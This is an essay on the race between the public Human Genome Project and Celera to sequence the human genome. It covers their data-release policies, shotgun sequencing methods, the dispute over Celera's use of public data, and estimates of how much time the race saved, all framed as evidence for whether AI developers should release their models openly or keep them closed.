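# Public and proprietary races for a strategic technology: the human genome and what it suggests about open and closed AI

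## The genome, the two rivals and the question for AI

The human genome is the complete set of DNA in a human cell. From May 1998 two organisations raced to read it. The public Human Genome Project was an international consortium that ran from 1990 to 2003, funded mainly by the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Celera Genomics was a company that the biologist Craig Venter set up to sequence the genome and sell access to the data. The public project gave its data away, daily where it could. The two had nearly the same data at nearly the same time but made opposite choices about who could use it. Comparisons that close are rare, and this one bears on a choice that some AI developers now face. Those with a declared public mission have to decide whether they do more good by letting anyone download their models or by keeping them on their own computers.

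### What the sequence is, and why people wanted it

DNA carries its information in four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Each base on one strand of the molecule pairs with a base on the other, so geneticists measure DNA's length in base pairs. Sequencing a piece of DNA means working out the order of its bases. A gene is a stretch of DNA that, in most cases, holds the instructions for making a protein, one of the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. The overview in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project* gives the human totals as 3 billion base pairs and about 20,000 to 25,000 genes. Genes take up only a small part of human DNA.

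Doctors wanted the sequence because small changes in a gene can cause disease, and finding the gene was miserable work. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, the fullest scholarly history of the project's data policy, put the time needed to locate and sequence a single disease gene around 1990 at up to ten years. Rival teams hunting the same gene often hid their results from each other. A finished sequence would let everyone look the region up. Scientists knew fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). (NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American side, so this is the project's own press release, and better methods would have raised the count to some extent anyway.)

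Industry had a commercial interest in the genome. Since the 1970s, biotechnology companies had been putting human genes into bacteria to make proteins such as insulin and growth hormone, and patenting the results. A complete sequence would contain every such gene, including those not yet found. Governments also saw a contest between nations. American planners worried about Japan, where a state-backed programme was already automating DNA sequencing with help from Fuji and Hitachi. In 1988, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment hoped that genome research would bring new products and jobs, but conceded that the size of the gain was too uncertain to justify the work as an economic investment alone.

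Many biologists thought the Human Genome Project was a mistake. Patrinos, DeLisi and Galas, who each directed biological research at the Department of Energy during the project, recall the opposition in *Notes from a Revolution*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, guessed that the project would take a hundred years, which the three former directors think was about right for 1985 technology. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg objected that most of the data would be useless because so little of the genome codes for protein. Others feared for their grants, and two of them said so at a Senate hearing in July 1990, the year the project began.

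### The public project

The project started at the Department of Energy, which had inherited the atomic bomb programme's interest in radiation damage. In the mid-1980s Charles DeLisi, then newly in charge of the department's health research, thought of sequencing the entire genome while reading a draft report on how to detect inherited mutations. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, hesitated and then took the lead, providing about two dollars for every one from Energy. The project officially began in 1990, with a budget of roughly $200 million a year for fifteen years and a target completion date of 2005.

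James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, was the first director of the NIH part. Francis Collins, a geneticist who had searched for disease genes, succeeded him in 1993 and in practice led the whole consortium. John Sulston, the central figure in Britain, ran the Sanger Centre near Cambridge and worked closely with Robert Waterston in St. Louis. The two had become known for sequencing the genome of a nematode worm.

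The Wellcome Trust joined the public project partly because of an earlier commercial rival. In the early 1990s, some years before Celera existed, the American entrepreneur Frederick Bourke offered to pay Sulston and Waterston to sequence the human genome for a company. Watson and Sulston wanted to keep the genome out of a private firm's hands, and at Watson's urging the Trust agreed to support Sulston's work instead. NIH and the Trust together paid for 90% of the consortium's human sequencing, which twenty centres in six countries carried out.

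Besides the human sequence, the planners of the Human Genome Project wanted maps and sequences of other organisms for comparison, cheaper machines, and the transfer of technology to private firms. They also reserved 3% of the budget, and later 5%, for the ELSI programme, which funded research on the ethical, legal and social implications of the work.

### Venter's quarrel with the NIH

In 1991 Venter was a government scientist at one of the NIH's institutes. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into a messenger molecule, RNA. Researchers can copy that RNA back into DNA, called complementary DNA, which contains only the parts of the genome that the cell is using to make proteins. Laboratories had large libraries of these copies but could not read them fast enough. Venter read only a short piece of each copy, 300 to 500 bases, which was enough to tell it from the others. He called the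 pieces expressed sequence tags, and with the new automatic sequencers he could produce almost a hundred a day.

*The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how a patent attorney at the biotechnology company Genentech pointed out that the fragments might be worth money, and how Reid Adler, the head of technology transfer at NIH, then persuaded Venter to apply for patents. The first application, in June 1991, covered 337 fragments from human brain tissue, and a second, in February 1992, covered 2,375 more. Both claimed the fragments and also the whole genes they came from, which nobody had sequenced and whose functions were in most cases unknown.

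NIH had a legal case for filing the patent applications. A 1980 law required federal laboratories to push their discoveries towards commercial use. Veggeberg's *HHS Secretary Sullivan To Determine If NIH Gene Patent Quest Is Over* reported at the time that officials also worried that publishing a fragment would prevent anyone from patenting the complete gene later. Bernadine Healy, the NIH director, backed the applications. Watson was furious, and said that "virtually any monkey" could do what Venter was doing. He and many other geneticists objected to patents on fragments that a machine had read in bulk before anyone knew what the genes did, though not to gene patents in general.

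The patent office rejected the first applications in 1992. Watson left the same year. Maxson Jones and her co-authors say that he resigned, while Donohue and Love, in the introduction to *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*, say that Healy fired him over the patents and several other matters. Harold Varmus, who replaced Healy, dropped the applications in early 1994. Venter had left in July 1992 for The Institute for Genomic Research, a new nonprofit laboratory backed by $70 million in venture capital. The institute passed its patent rights to a profit-making partner, Human Genome Sciences. By early 1994 that company had filed for patents on 9,900 sequences, and a competitor, Incyte, said it had filed for patents on 40,000 more.

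The bulk patenting of human gene fragments began in the US government agency that was paying for most of the American genome effort, on the advice of the agency's own lawyers.

### Celera

Venter's next disagreement with NIH was about method. In 1994 his institute asked for money to sequence a bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, by breaking up all its DNA at once and reassembling the pieces by computer. NIH turned the proposal down because its reviewers thought the method would not work, according to a recollection in Lewis's *Sequencing Stakes*. Venter's team went ahead anyway and in 1995 published the first complete genome of a bacterium.

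Celera tried the same approach on a much larger genome. Venter launched it in May 1998 with PE Corporation, whose Applied Biosystems business made the automated sequencing machines that both sides came to rely on. He promised to sequence the human genome within three years, four years ahead of the public project and for less money. He thought the consortium was slow, expensive and too busy arguing over credit.

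Accounts differ on what Venter meant to do with the data. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, a history for general readers, reports that he planned to reserve it for paying customers, and to seek preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes and full patents on a few hundred. But *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* records that Celera also said it would release data every three months. When the public side complained that this broke the public project's rule of daily release, Venter answered that Celera was a company and need not release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Celera therefore planned from the start to release some data, on a schedule and terms it would set.

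The main dates are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The public project formally begins, with 2005 as its target |
| February 1996 | Its scientists, meeting in Bermuda, agree to put new sequence in the public domain, daily if possible (the Bermuda Principles) |
| May 1998 | Venter launches Celera |
| 26 June 2000 | The two sides jointly announce their drafts, with President Clinton at the White House |
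| February 2001 | The public project publishes its draft in *Nature* and Celera publishes in *Science* |
| April 2003 | The public project declares its sequence complete |
| 29 April 2026 | Venter dies, aged 79 |

A draft sequence covers most of the DNA but still has gaps and errors. The public project's draft of June 2000 covered 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. The version of April 2003 covered 92%, with fewer than 400 gaps and far fewer errors. Another consortium filled in the rest in 2022. Nobody had a complete human genome at the joint White House announcement in 2000, which Scientific American's obituary *Human genome decoder J. Craig Venter dies at age 79* describes as a draw that Venter agreed to under heavy pressure from the Clinton administration.

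### Heroes and villains

In the popular version, a selfless public side saved the genome from a greedy company. This story took hold before Celera was founded. Hamilton Smith, a microbiologist who later worked with Venter, described their first conversation, in a hotel bar in Bilbao in 1993, to Gitschier in *A Half-Century of Inspiration*. He asked Venter where his horns were, because "in academia you are the devil".

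Historians now dispute that version. Donohue and Love argue that it becomes less convincing as one reads the archives, which document serious efforts by the two sides to work together. Donohue had access to the files because he was NHGRI's historian for more than a decade. His job also gives his conclusion some weight, since the heroic story flatters the institute that employed him. Maxson Jones and colleagues give an example. In 1998 Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's share of the project, and others at the department considered a joint sequencing effort with Celera, but the plan faded once the leaders of the Wellcome Trust found out.

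Sturdy's revision goes further, because it concerns the motives for openness. In September 1994 the drug company Merck put an initial $10 million into a programme under which university researchers would produce gene fragments in bulk and publish them all. Merck did this to protect its business. If small biotechnology firms owned the fragments, every drug company would have to buy permission from them before it could develop a product, and published fragments were much harder for anyone to own. Sturdy concludes that the public store of genome data served the large drug companies first, and that talk of public virtue has hidden this. The evidence is good for gene fragments, where the companies' money and arguments are on record, but weaker for the public project's own sequence. Maxson Jones and her co-authors trace the rule of daily release to the working habits of the worm biologists, who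 shared data early to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Sulston's socialist politics and a shared dislike of broad patents also mattered.

So a public body may seek patents, and a profit-seeking company may pay to give data away. Anyone drawing lessons from the case has to look first at what each side did with its data and what followed, and then at what kind of organisation it was.

### From genome data to AI models

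The sequence could be in the public domain, or it could be controlled through patents or contracts. Anyone may read, copy, build on or sell material in the public domain. A patent gives its holder the sole right, for a limited time, to make, use or sell an invention. It binds everybody, but the holder has to publish the invention to get it. Data can also be restricted by contract, without a patent. Under such a contract, customers may not pass the data on or use it commercially without a licence. The contract binds only the people who sign it, but the owner can keep the data from everyone else.

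Similar choices arise with AI. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes its training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Much like Celera's customers, they accept terms to use something they never hold themselves.

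A mission-driven developer is an AI developer that has declared a public purpose and written it into its charter or legal form. It talks about its purpose as the public genome project did, but it often funds itself as Celera hoped to, with investors' money and access fees. The question is whether such a developer serves the public better by releasing its models openly or by keeping them closed. The genome race offers evidence on how each policy affected the speed of the work, later research, the handling of ethical and safety rules, and the division of the benefits. How well that evidence applies to AI depends on how much a model that acts on instructions resembles a sequence that scientists consult.

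## How the two sides sequenced the genome, and how Celera used the public data

Celera and the public project published drafts of nearly the same length in the same week of February 2001. Celera had built its draft partly from the public project's data, and the two sides argued until 2004 over how much the draft relied on that data. The answer depends on how each side assembled fragments of DNA into a sequence.

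### Shotgun sequencing

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only 500 to 750 bases per reaction, while even a small human chromosome has tens of millions. Both sides therefore relied on shotgun sequencing, which Frederick Sanger and others developed around 1980. The laboratory breaks many copies of the DNA into short random pieces and sequences each one to produce a read. Because the copies break in different places, the reads overlap, and a computer joins those whose ends match. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a later review, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces fit by shared sequence instead of by shape. An unbroken stretch of joined reads is called a contig. A scaffold is a series of contigs in a known order, with gaps of roughly known size between them.

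The rivals differed over how much DNA to break up at once.

The public project's scientists cut the genome into overlapping stretches of about 170,000 bases and put each into bacteria, which copied it. These copies are called BAC clones (for bacterial artificial chromosome). To map the clones, technicians cut each of 354,000 with an enzyme and measured the fragments, since two clones with many fragment lengths in common probably come from overlapping DNA. They also looked in the clones for landmarks, short sequences whose positions in the genome were known from earlier maps. They used the map to choose about 33,000 clones to sequence. The centres then shotgun-sequenced these clones one at a time and merged the sequences of neighbouring clones. A draft of a clone took roughly five reads per base, and a finished version took ten, plus extra reads aimed at the remaining gaps.

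This took planning, but the software only had to assemble 170,000 bases at a time, and the researchers knew where on the genome each assembled piece belonged. In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, put the cost of mapping and preparing the clones at only around a tenth of the total, so they saw little to save by skipping those steps.

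Celera skipped the public project's mapping step and broke up the whole genome at once. James Weber and Eugene Myers had proposed this for human DNA in 1997. The proposal was poorly received, but Myers went on to work on Celera's assembly software. *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, by Venter, Adams and colleagues, is the company's own account of the work. Celera's staff took DNA from five people, broke it into pieces of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases, and read about 543 bases at both ends of each piece. Two reads from the same piece are called a mate pair. Celera did not read the middle of the piece, but its length gives the distance between the two reads. When the two reads fall in different contigs (continuous stretches of assembled sequence), the pair shows the order and orientation of the contigs and how far apart they are.

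Celera's sequencing ran from 8 September 1999 to 17 June 2000, with about 65 production staff and a capacity of 175,000 reads a day. New capillary machines made this possible. Maxson Jones and colleagues explain that these machines used thin tubes instead of slabs of gel and could run around the clock. Celera's software then compared every read with every other to find overlaps of at least 40 bases that differed by no more than 6%, which took 40 computers four to five days. Next, the software joined reads whose overlaps conflicted with no other read, and linked the resulting contigs into scaffolds wherever at least two mate pairs gave consistent links.

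### How much of the genome random reads miss

Eric Lander, later a leader of the public project, and the mathematician Michael Waterman published the theory of shotgun coverage in 1988. Let *N* be the number of reads, *L* their average length and *G* the length of the genome. The coverage is

c = NL/G

which is the number of reads that cover the average base. Reads land at random, so some bases have more than *c* reads over them and some have none. A single read misses a given base with probability 1 − L/G. All *N* reads miss it with probability (1 − L/G)^N, and because L/G is tiny this is very nearly e^(−c). So e^(−c) is the fraction of the genome that one should expect no read to cover.

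Venter and colleagues had 27,271,853 reads with an average length of 543 bases. They took *G* as 2.9 billion, which leaves out some dense, highly repetitive regions that neither side could sequence. That gives

c = 27,271,853 × 543 / 2,900,000,000 ≈ 5.11

and e^(−5.11) is about 0.006. Celera's own reads should have missed about 0.6% of the genome, or 17.5 million bases. At eightfold coverage, the level Celera reached by adding public data, the missing part shrinks to 0.034%, just under a million bases.

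The same reasoning predicts the number of separate contigs. A contig ends where the next read doesn't overlap the last one by at least the 40 bases the software required, so the expected number is N × e^(−c(1 − 40/L)).

| | Celera's own reads | With public data added | Celera's original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5.11 | 8 | 10 |
| Fraction of bases with no read | 0.60% | 0.034% | 0.0045% |
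| Bases with no read | 17.5 million | 970,000 | 130,000 |
| Expected contigs | 240,000 | 26,000 | 5,000 |

In 1998 Venter forecast that tenfold coverage would leave fewer than 5,000 contigs, which is about what the formula gives in the last column. Maynard Olson, a geneticist on the public side, expected more than 100,000 separate components, far too many to place on the chromosomes.

The formula counts only the bases that no read covers and ignores reads that cannot be placed. Human DNA produces many of these because roughly half of it consists of repeats, sequences that occur in more than one place. Suppose a stretch of 6,000 bases occurs in nearly identical form on two chromosomes. A 543-base read from inside one copy matches reads from the other copy as well as it matches its true neighbours, so the software may join the two chromosomes or merge the two copies into one. Extra coverage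 does not solve this, because the additional reads from inside the repeat are just as ambiguous. Mate pairs help a good deal, since the two ends of a 10,000-base piece can sit in unique sequence on either side of the repeat. Celera's software also looked for contigs with suspiciously many reads, a sign that it had merged several copies.

Even so, repeats caused serious problems. Each of the two assemblies that Celera published had over 100,000 gaps inside its scaffolds at roughly eightfold coverage, about four times as many as the formula predicts. Venter and colleagues say that the gaps in the whole-genome assembly generally correspond to repeats, and only occasionally to DNA with no reads. The software also left 26% of the reads out of that assembly. Repeats cause fewer problems for the public method because it assembles each clone separately, so a repeat elsewhere in the genome cannot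 interfere.

### How Celera used the public data

Celera first planned to sequence to tenfold coverage over three years. It stopped at about fivefold and made up the difference with data from GenBank, the US government's public sequence database, where the consortium deposited its results. Reaching tenfold on its own would have required another 26 million reads, which would have taken Celera five months at full capacity or nine at its average pace.

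On 1 September 2000 Celera downloaded about 4.4 billion bases of public sequence, more than one genome's worth because the clones overlap. A fifth was finished, three quarters was rough draft, and the rest was single unassembled reads. Celera had found evidence that about 2% of the public contigs were wrongly assembled, so to avoid inheriting the errors it shredded each contig into artificial reads of 550 bases. Each read overlapped the next by half its length, so that two reads covered every base. Because the clones also overlapped, the resulting 16.05 million artificial reads gave 2.96-fold coverage of the genome. Celera combined them with 27.27 million reads of its own and ran the assembler on the full set.

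Celera used the public data in two assemblies. In the whole-genome assembly, the software had no information on where in the genome the artificial reads cut from the public sequence belonged. Celera then filled some of the remaining gaps with the public project's assembled sequence, a step it called external gap "walking". For the compartmentalised assembly, Celera first used the public clones to help sort all the data into 3,845 regions, then shredded and assembled each region separately. This version had better coverage, and all the biology in the paper is based on it. Both assemblies needed the public landmarks to place scaffolds on chromosomes, and the compartmentalised one also used the public clone map.

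### The dispute of 2002 to 2004

Sulston (2002) recalls in his memoir, *The Common Thread*, that the public side had expected Celera's sequence to be better than theirs, since Celera had both sets of data, and could hardly believe it when the two looked about equal. In March 2002 Waterston and colleagues objected in print that Celera had never shown an assembly of its own reads alone, so its paper was neither a test of the whole-genome method nor an independent sequence of the human genome.

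Their main technical criticism concerned the shredding. Real shotgun reads fall at random and leave gaps, but the artificial reads were evenly spaced and overlapped generously without gaps, so an assembler could in principle put the public contigs back together. Waterston and colleagues tested this by cutting the finished sequence of chromosome 22 into 550-base reads and running an assembler on them. They measured the length for which half of the sequence lay in contigs at least that long. With evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage, it was 421,000 bases. With random reads, it was about 2,000 at twofold coverage and only 11,000 at fivefold. They also noted that the whole-genome assembly came in nearly 119,000 scaffolds, and that those large enough to place on chromosomes held only about 80% of the sequence that both sides were trying to obtain.

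They expected the method to be useful for the mouse genome, and doubted only whether it could produce a finished sequence efficiently on its own.

Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera a few weeks later in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They wrote that Celera had shredded 677,708 separate public contigs in no particular order, not the consortium's assembled genome, and that the long-range order came from Celera's 27 million paired reads. The DNA fragments that produced those pairs, including their unread middles, covered the genome almost 39 times. They also thought a single finished chromosome was too easy a test. The whole genome contains about a hundred times as many copies of each repeat, and most of the public data was rough, so an assembler has to tolerate errors. They reran the simulation, adding these conditions one by one.

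| Simulation, by who ran it | Half of the sequence lies in contigs of at least |
|---|---|
| *Waterston and colleagues* | |
| Chromosome 22, even twofold reads | 421,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, random fivefold reads | 11,000 |
| *Myers and colleagues* | |
| Chromosome 22, even twofold reads, exact matches only | 2,488,500 |
| The same, allowing 6% differences | 256,000 |
| The same, mixed with all the other public data | 20,400 |
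| All the public data | 6,800 |

Myers and colleagues had the stronger argument about the shredding. The public contigs averaged about 6,500 bases before they were shredded, and the simulation reassembled them into two million fragments averaging 1,700. Since the shredded data could not rebuild the original contigs, it is very unlikely to have carried over the order of the whole genome. But when chromosome 22 was assembled with the rest of the data, the result was 20,400 bases, still longer than random fivefold reads gave in the other simulation, though the two teams used different software. The artificial reads did carry useful local structure where the public sequence was already finished. Sulston later accepted that some of the assembly information would have been lost, but said that enough would have remained to help over short distances.

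The reply was much weaker on everything else. It did not deny that Celera had filled gaps with assembled public sequence and used the public maps for placement, and it conceded that neither assembly was a completely "pure" use of the method. Phil Green, who wrote the assembly software that the public centres used but had stayed out of the consortium, agreed with Waterston and colleagues. *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* (Maher, 2002) quotes him saying that Celera's paper had explicitly claimed a whole-genome assembly and that "you can't allow false claims to persist in the literature".

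Celera needed an assembly from its own reads. It made one in December 2001, leaving out the shredded public sequence and using improved software, after the same approach had worked well on the mouse. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, reported the result in February 2004. By then the public project had a nearly finished genome to check it against. The new assembly contained 92.7% of that reference, with about 97% of the matching sequence in the right order. Adding shredded public data raised the 92.7% figure by only 3.4 percentage points.

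They also compared the 2001 drafts with the reference. Celera's two versions and the public draft each covered 86 to 88% of it, and together they covered 96.7%. If Celera had merely rebuilt the public data and added a little, its drafts would have contained nearly everything in the public one, but they did not. Venter told The Scientist, in *Celera defends human sequence*, that he hoped the result "puts to rest, once and for all, all this whining".

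Istrail and colleagues showed that Celera's reads were good enough to make a high-quality draft, which Waterston and colleagues had left open. They did not show that Celera had such a draft when it published in 2001, and the software that made it came later. The new assembly also used public data, including the public landmarks and 104,000 read pairs from the ends of public BAC clones. Gaps and repeats accounted for most of the 7.3% it lacked, since the formula predicts that only 0.5% would go unread at the 5.3-fold coverage that Istrail and colleagues give. Another study that year, by a team that included two of the Celera authors, identified the weakness more precisely. According to The Scientist's *Refining the genome*, the whole-genome method did very well on 95% of the sequence but failed badly on duplications longer than 20,000 bases that are more than 98% identical.

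### Why the copying ran one way

Celera broke no rule by using the public project's data, which was in the public domain, and Sulston himself says the company was entitled to it. The public project could not use Celera's data in the same way, because Celera's terms forbade users to pass it on. A public centre that included Celera's sequence in its daily releases would have invited a lawsuit. Celera also dropped the quarterly releases it had promised, saying it had no interim assemblies to report. Until February 2001, only its paying customers could see its human data.

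Venter and colleagues estimated that Celera held about 240 million bases that GenBank lacked. The public project could not use them to fill its gaps. As Sulston points out, a closed database that runs beside an open one will always hold more, because it contains the open data as well as its own. The same advantage arises in any field where two rivals work on the same thing and only one publishes as it goes.

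Both sides also sequenced the mouse genome. By May 2001 a public and private consortium had released threefold coverage for free. In July Celera announced a fivefold assembly, and some laboratories paid for access to it while saying that they looked forward to the free finished version. Venter called for an end to public funding of mouse sequencing, as he had for the human genome. The funding continued, but if it had ended, Celera would have been the only source.

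The closed side's advantage has two limits. It lasts only until the open side finishes, after which the closed side has little left to sell, and it applies much more to data than to methods. Once Celera had published its methods, the public side could use the same approach, and the mouse consortium combined whole-genome shotgun sequencing with clone-based sequencing. In 2004 Celera put its human assemblies into GenBank and released its assembler's source code. This ended the asymmetry, but by then the public genome was nearly complete.

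### Who won

The two drafts were not independent, though claims of victory usually rest on comparing them. Celera did its own sequencing in nine months in one building, a remarkable feat of organisation. Its scaffolds were also far longer than the consortium's, with half of its sequence in scaffolds over 3.56 million bases, against 0.27 million for the consortium. But Celera's draft also relied on the public project's clones and maps, and about three of its eight layers of coverage came from public data, so Celera did not match the government project in a fraction of the time on its own.

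The public side overclaimed as well. Sulston wrote that without the public project there would have been no draft genome. The 2004 paper makes that hard to believe, because Celera's reads contained most of the genome. Without a public rival, Celera would have produced its draft later and needed another way to place it on the chromosomes. Perhaps nobody outside the company could have used it freely. Lander was referring to access when he said that "the good guys won", so his claim does not depend on whose contigs were longer.

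The race therefore cannot show how fast a closed developer works without an open one to draw on. The nearest thing to a Celera-only genome dates from December 2001, ten months after the two drafts came out, and it still relied on public landmarks.

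## Whether the race brought the genome sooner

For most of the 1990s the public project's leaders promised a finished human genome by 2005, with no draft before then. Within ten months of Celera's launch in May 1998, they had changed the timetable twice.

| Timetable announced | Draft due | Finished sequence due |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | none planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | end of 2001 | end of 2003 |
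| March 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| *Actual dates* | 26 June 2000 | April 2003 |

The public side had been arguing about a faster timetable since 1994, and some of what made one possible was already on its way when Celera entered the race. Celera is therefore not clearly the cause of the speedup, although the timing suggests it.

### The faster plan of 1994

In September 1994, on a flight home to St. Louis after visiting Sulston, Waterston calculated that two or three laboratories could sequence nearly the whole genome in five years. Sulston describes the plan in his memoir. Each laboratory would produce 200 million bases a year, at an accuracy of 99.9% instead of 99.99%. Both men's laboratories were then producing ten million or fewer. Most of the finishing, the slow manual work of closing gaps and correcting errors, would come later. The two men offered to sequence a third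 of the genome each and to have a usable version ready by 2002.

Lander was one of the few people who disputed the arithmetic, because he thought the laboratories needed two more years to automate. Others feared that once a draft existed, nobody would pay to finish it. In 1995 the Wellcome Trust gave Sulston's Sanger Centre about £60 million, enough to sequence a sixth of the genome, and NIH gave Waterston a quarter of what he had asked for in the first year. NIH then spread its money over six pilot projects, which had two years to produce just 3% of the sequence to a high standard.

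Collins still defends that caution, arguing that the newer centres had to learn to do the work well before they did it fast. Mike Dexter, who chaired the British review and later ran the Trust, says that waiting let the funders buy better machines for less. Sulston thinks the funders made a big mistake. The idea of a quick draft was nearly four years old when Celera appeared, and the public project's funders had declined to pay for it.

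### What the public side changed after May 1998

The British money came first. News of Venter's company broke on Friday 8 May, and the following Wednesday Sulston asked the Trust's governors to raise the Sanger Centre's share from a sixth to a third. They agreed that day. The Financial Times' *Wellcome Trust puts $184m into gene race* (1998) reported the extra money as $184 million over seven years.

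At the end of May the project's leaders met at Airlie House in Virginia to prepare a new five-year plan. As Sulston recalls, they more or less agreed to produce a draft by sequencing clones from the whole genome lightly, perhaps threefold instead of the usual sixfold, while also speeding up the finished sequence. Phil Green and Richard Durbin, who ran computing at the Sanger Centre, strongly disagreed. Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues (1998) published the plan in October as *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. They promised a draft of at least 90% of the genome at 99% accuracy by the end of 2001, and a finished sequence two years later, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the double helix. The centres had finished about 6% of the genome by then, and the planners called the goal "audacious".

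Four months later, at a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed going faster still and having the draft ready by spring 2000. He had worked out the idea about a week earlier and had not told his own staff. Waterston, who joined by telephone, doubted that the centres could do it. Sulston backed Collins because biologists could use unfinished sequence, and because publishing it would prevent anyone from patenting the sequence itself. By his account in the memoir, that settled the argument.

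To meet the new date, the funders concentrated their money on five centres. NIH gave $81.6 million to three American centres: $34.9 million to Lander's at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, $33.3 million to Waterston's and $13.4 million to Richard Gibbs's at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. The Department of Energy put $40 million into its Joint Genome Institute, and the Wellcome Trust released £48 million to the Sanger Centre for the next twelve months, according to CORDIS's *human genome project accelerates towards goal*. The five centres, which called themselves the G5, held a conference call every Friday in which each had to report its weekly output. Five American laboratories from the pilot phase got nothing in that round. André Rosenthal, who had fought to get the German government to accept free data release, complained that the announcement made his group look unnecessary.

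The centres also bought the same new capillary sequencers that Celera was installing, at $300,000 each. Lander ordered 125 and the Sanger Centre 30. The machines worked badly for the first few months, but by January 2000, according to Collins, Morgan and Patrinos in *The Human Genome Project* (2003), the twenty public centres together were sequencing 1,000 bases a second around the clock. That is 86 million bases a day, compared with the roughly 95 million that Celera's machines could read.

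### How much of this Celera caused

Russo, in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, reports that Waterston told geneticists in 2000 that the project had sped up because of the new machines and Celera's announcement, and illustrated the second reason with a large photograph of a scowling Venter. This is good evidence, since Waterston had no reason to flatter his rival. In *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* (1998), the journalist Smaglik had already presented the promise of a draft as the public leaders' response to Celera. When NHGRI brought the G5's leaders back together for its *Human Genome Project and G5 Overview* (2023), two of them described Celera's launch as the catalyst.

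NHGRI's 1999 explanation for the faster schedule did not mention Celera. *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* credited the pilot projects, which had finished close to 10% of the genome and cut the cost to between 20 and 30 cents a base. In Russo's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*, Collins talked about economies of scale. Collins and colleagues later admitted that attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and that the Houston plan needed a tenfold rise within months. The pilot results and economies of scale were real reasons to expand, but they hardly explain why managers would risk the project on expanding that fast. Collins gave a better explanation in May 1999, when he warned the smaller partners that some in Congress wanted to shut the project down and that 1999 would make or break it.

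However, several facts suggest that the public project was already preparing to speed up before Celera. Sulston and his colleagues had prepared their request to the Trust before anyone had heard of the company, and yourgenome treats the timing as a coincidence. NIH and the Department of Energy had already spent months on their new plan. The public centres had wanted capillary machines for years, and American public money had helped develop the technology. The Whitehead Institute had overhauled its production by February 1998, three months before Celera's launch, because it was about to lose its funding. Lauren Linton, who managed that overhaul, describes it in WHYY's *25 years later* (2025).

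The pending request does not prove that the Trust would have granted the money without Celera. In 1995 the Trust had paid for only half of what Sulston asked for. Michael Morgan, the Trust official who worked on the new request with him, at first feared that the governors might reject it, seeing no point in paying for work a company was about to do. The governors had favourable reviews and might have approved the request anyway, but Morgan remembers that by the Wednesday "everyone's dander was up".

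The sequencing machines are a similar case. They were coming anyway, but the centres bought so many so quickly because Celera was going to have 230 of them. Tony White, who ran the company that owned both Celera and the machine-maker, told Forbes that Celera's launch had "set off an arms race" in which everyone had to buy his company's equipment. The company's instrument business sold over $1 billion worth the following year.

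Celera's influence is clearest in the decision to produce a draft first. The funders had refused to back a draft in 1995, but the project's leaders accepted the idea three weeks after hearing about Celera, although the scientific objections had not changed. Celera's effect on the date of the finished sequence is less clear. At the 2023 reunion, one of the leaders said it was "simply not true" that the project finished in 2003 only because of Celera, though he agreed that the company had changed how the project got there.

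### An estimate in months

The estimates below of how much time the race saved rest on untestable assumptions about what the public centres would have done without it.

For the draft, the low estimate assumes that the centres would have chosen to make one anyway, but would have expanded at the fastest rate their experience supported, threefold a year. In reality their output grew about tenfold between February 1999 and January 2000, and one can suppose that it then stayed level for the five months until the announcement. If *r* is the yearly output at the start, they produced

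r × [(11/12) × 9/ln 10 + (5/12) × 10] ≈ 7.75r

over those sixteen months. With threefold growth a year, total output after *t* years is r(3^t − 1)/ln 3, which reaches 7.75r after about 25 months. The draft would then have come out in March 2001, nine months late. With twofold growth it would have taken 32 months, until October 2001. That is close to the end-of-2001 date in the October 1998 plan, which suggests that the model is not far off.

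The high estimate assumes that the centres produced no draft. Waterston estimated in 1999 that they could finish about half the genome by the end of 2000 if they kept to the old method. At a steady pace from there to completion at the end of 2003, they would have reached 90% in May 2003, 35 months after the real draft.

The low estimate, based on the G5 leaders' account, is that the race did not bring the finished sequence any sooner. The high estimate assumes that the project would have taken until the end of 2005 without the race.

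| | Reached | Months gained, low estimate | Months gained, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | June 2000 | 9 | 35 |
| Finished sequence | April 2003 | 0 | 32 |

The high estimate for the draft is too high, because the centres were already releasing unfinished sequence, which in 1998 was accumulating about twice as fast as finished sequence. The race seems most likely to have brought the draft forward by one to two years. It probably brought the finished sequence forward by much less. By November 2002 the centres could finish 1.4 billion bases a year at 9 cents each, against goals of 500 million and 25 cents. With costs falling that fast, the project was unlikely to take until 2005 even without the race. But some of that capacity existed because of the race, so the gain was probably more than zero, and about six months is a reasonable guess.

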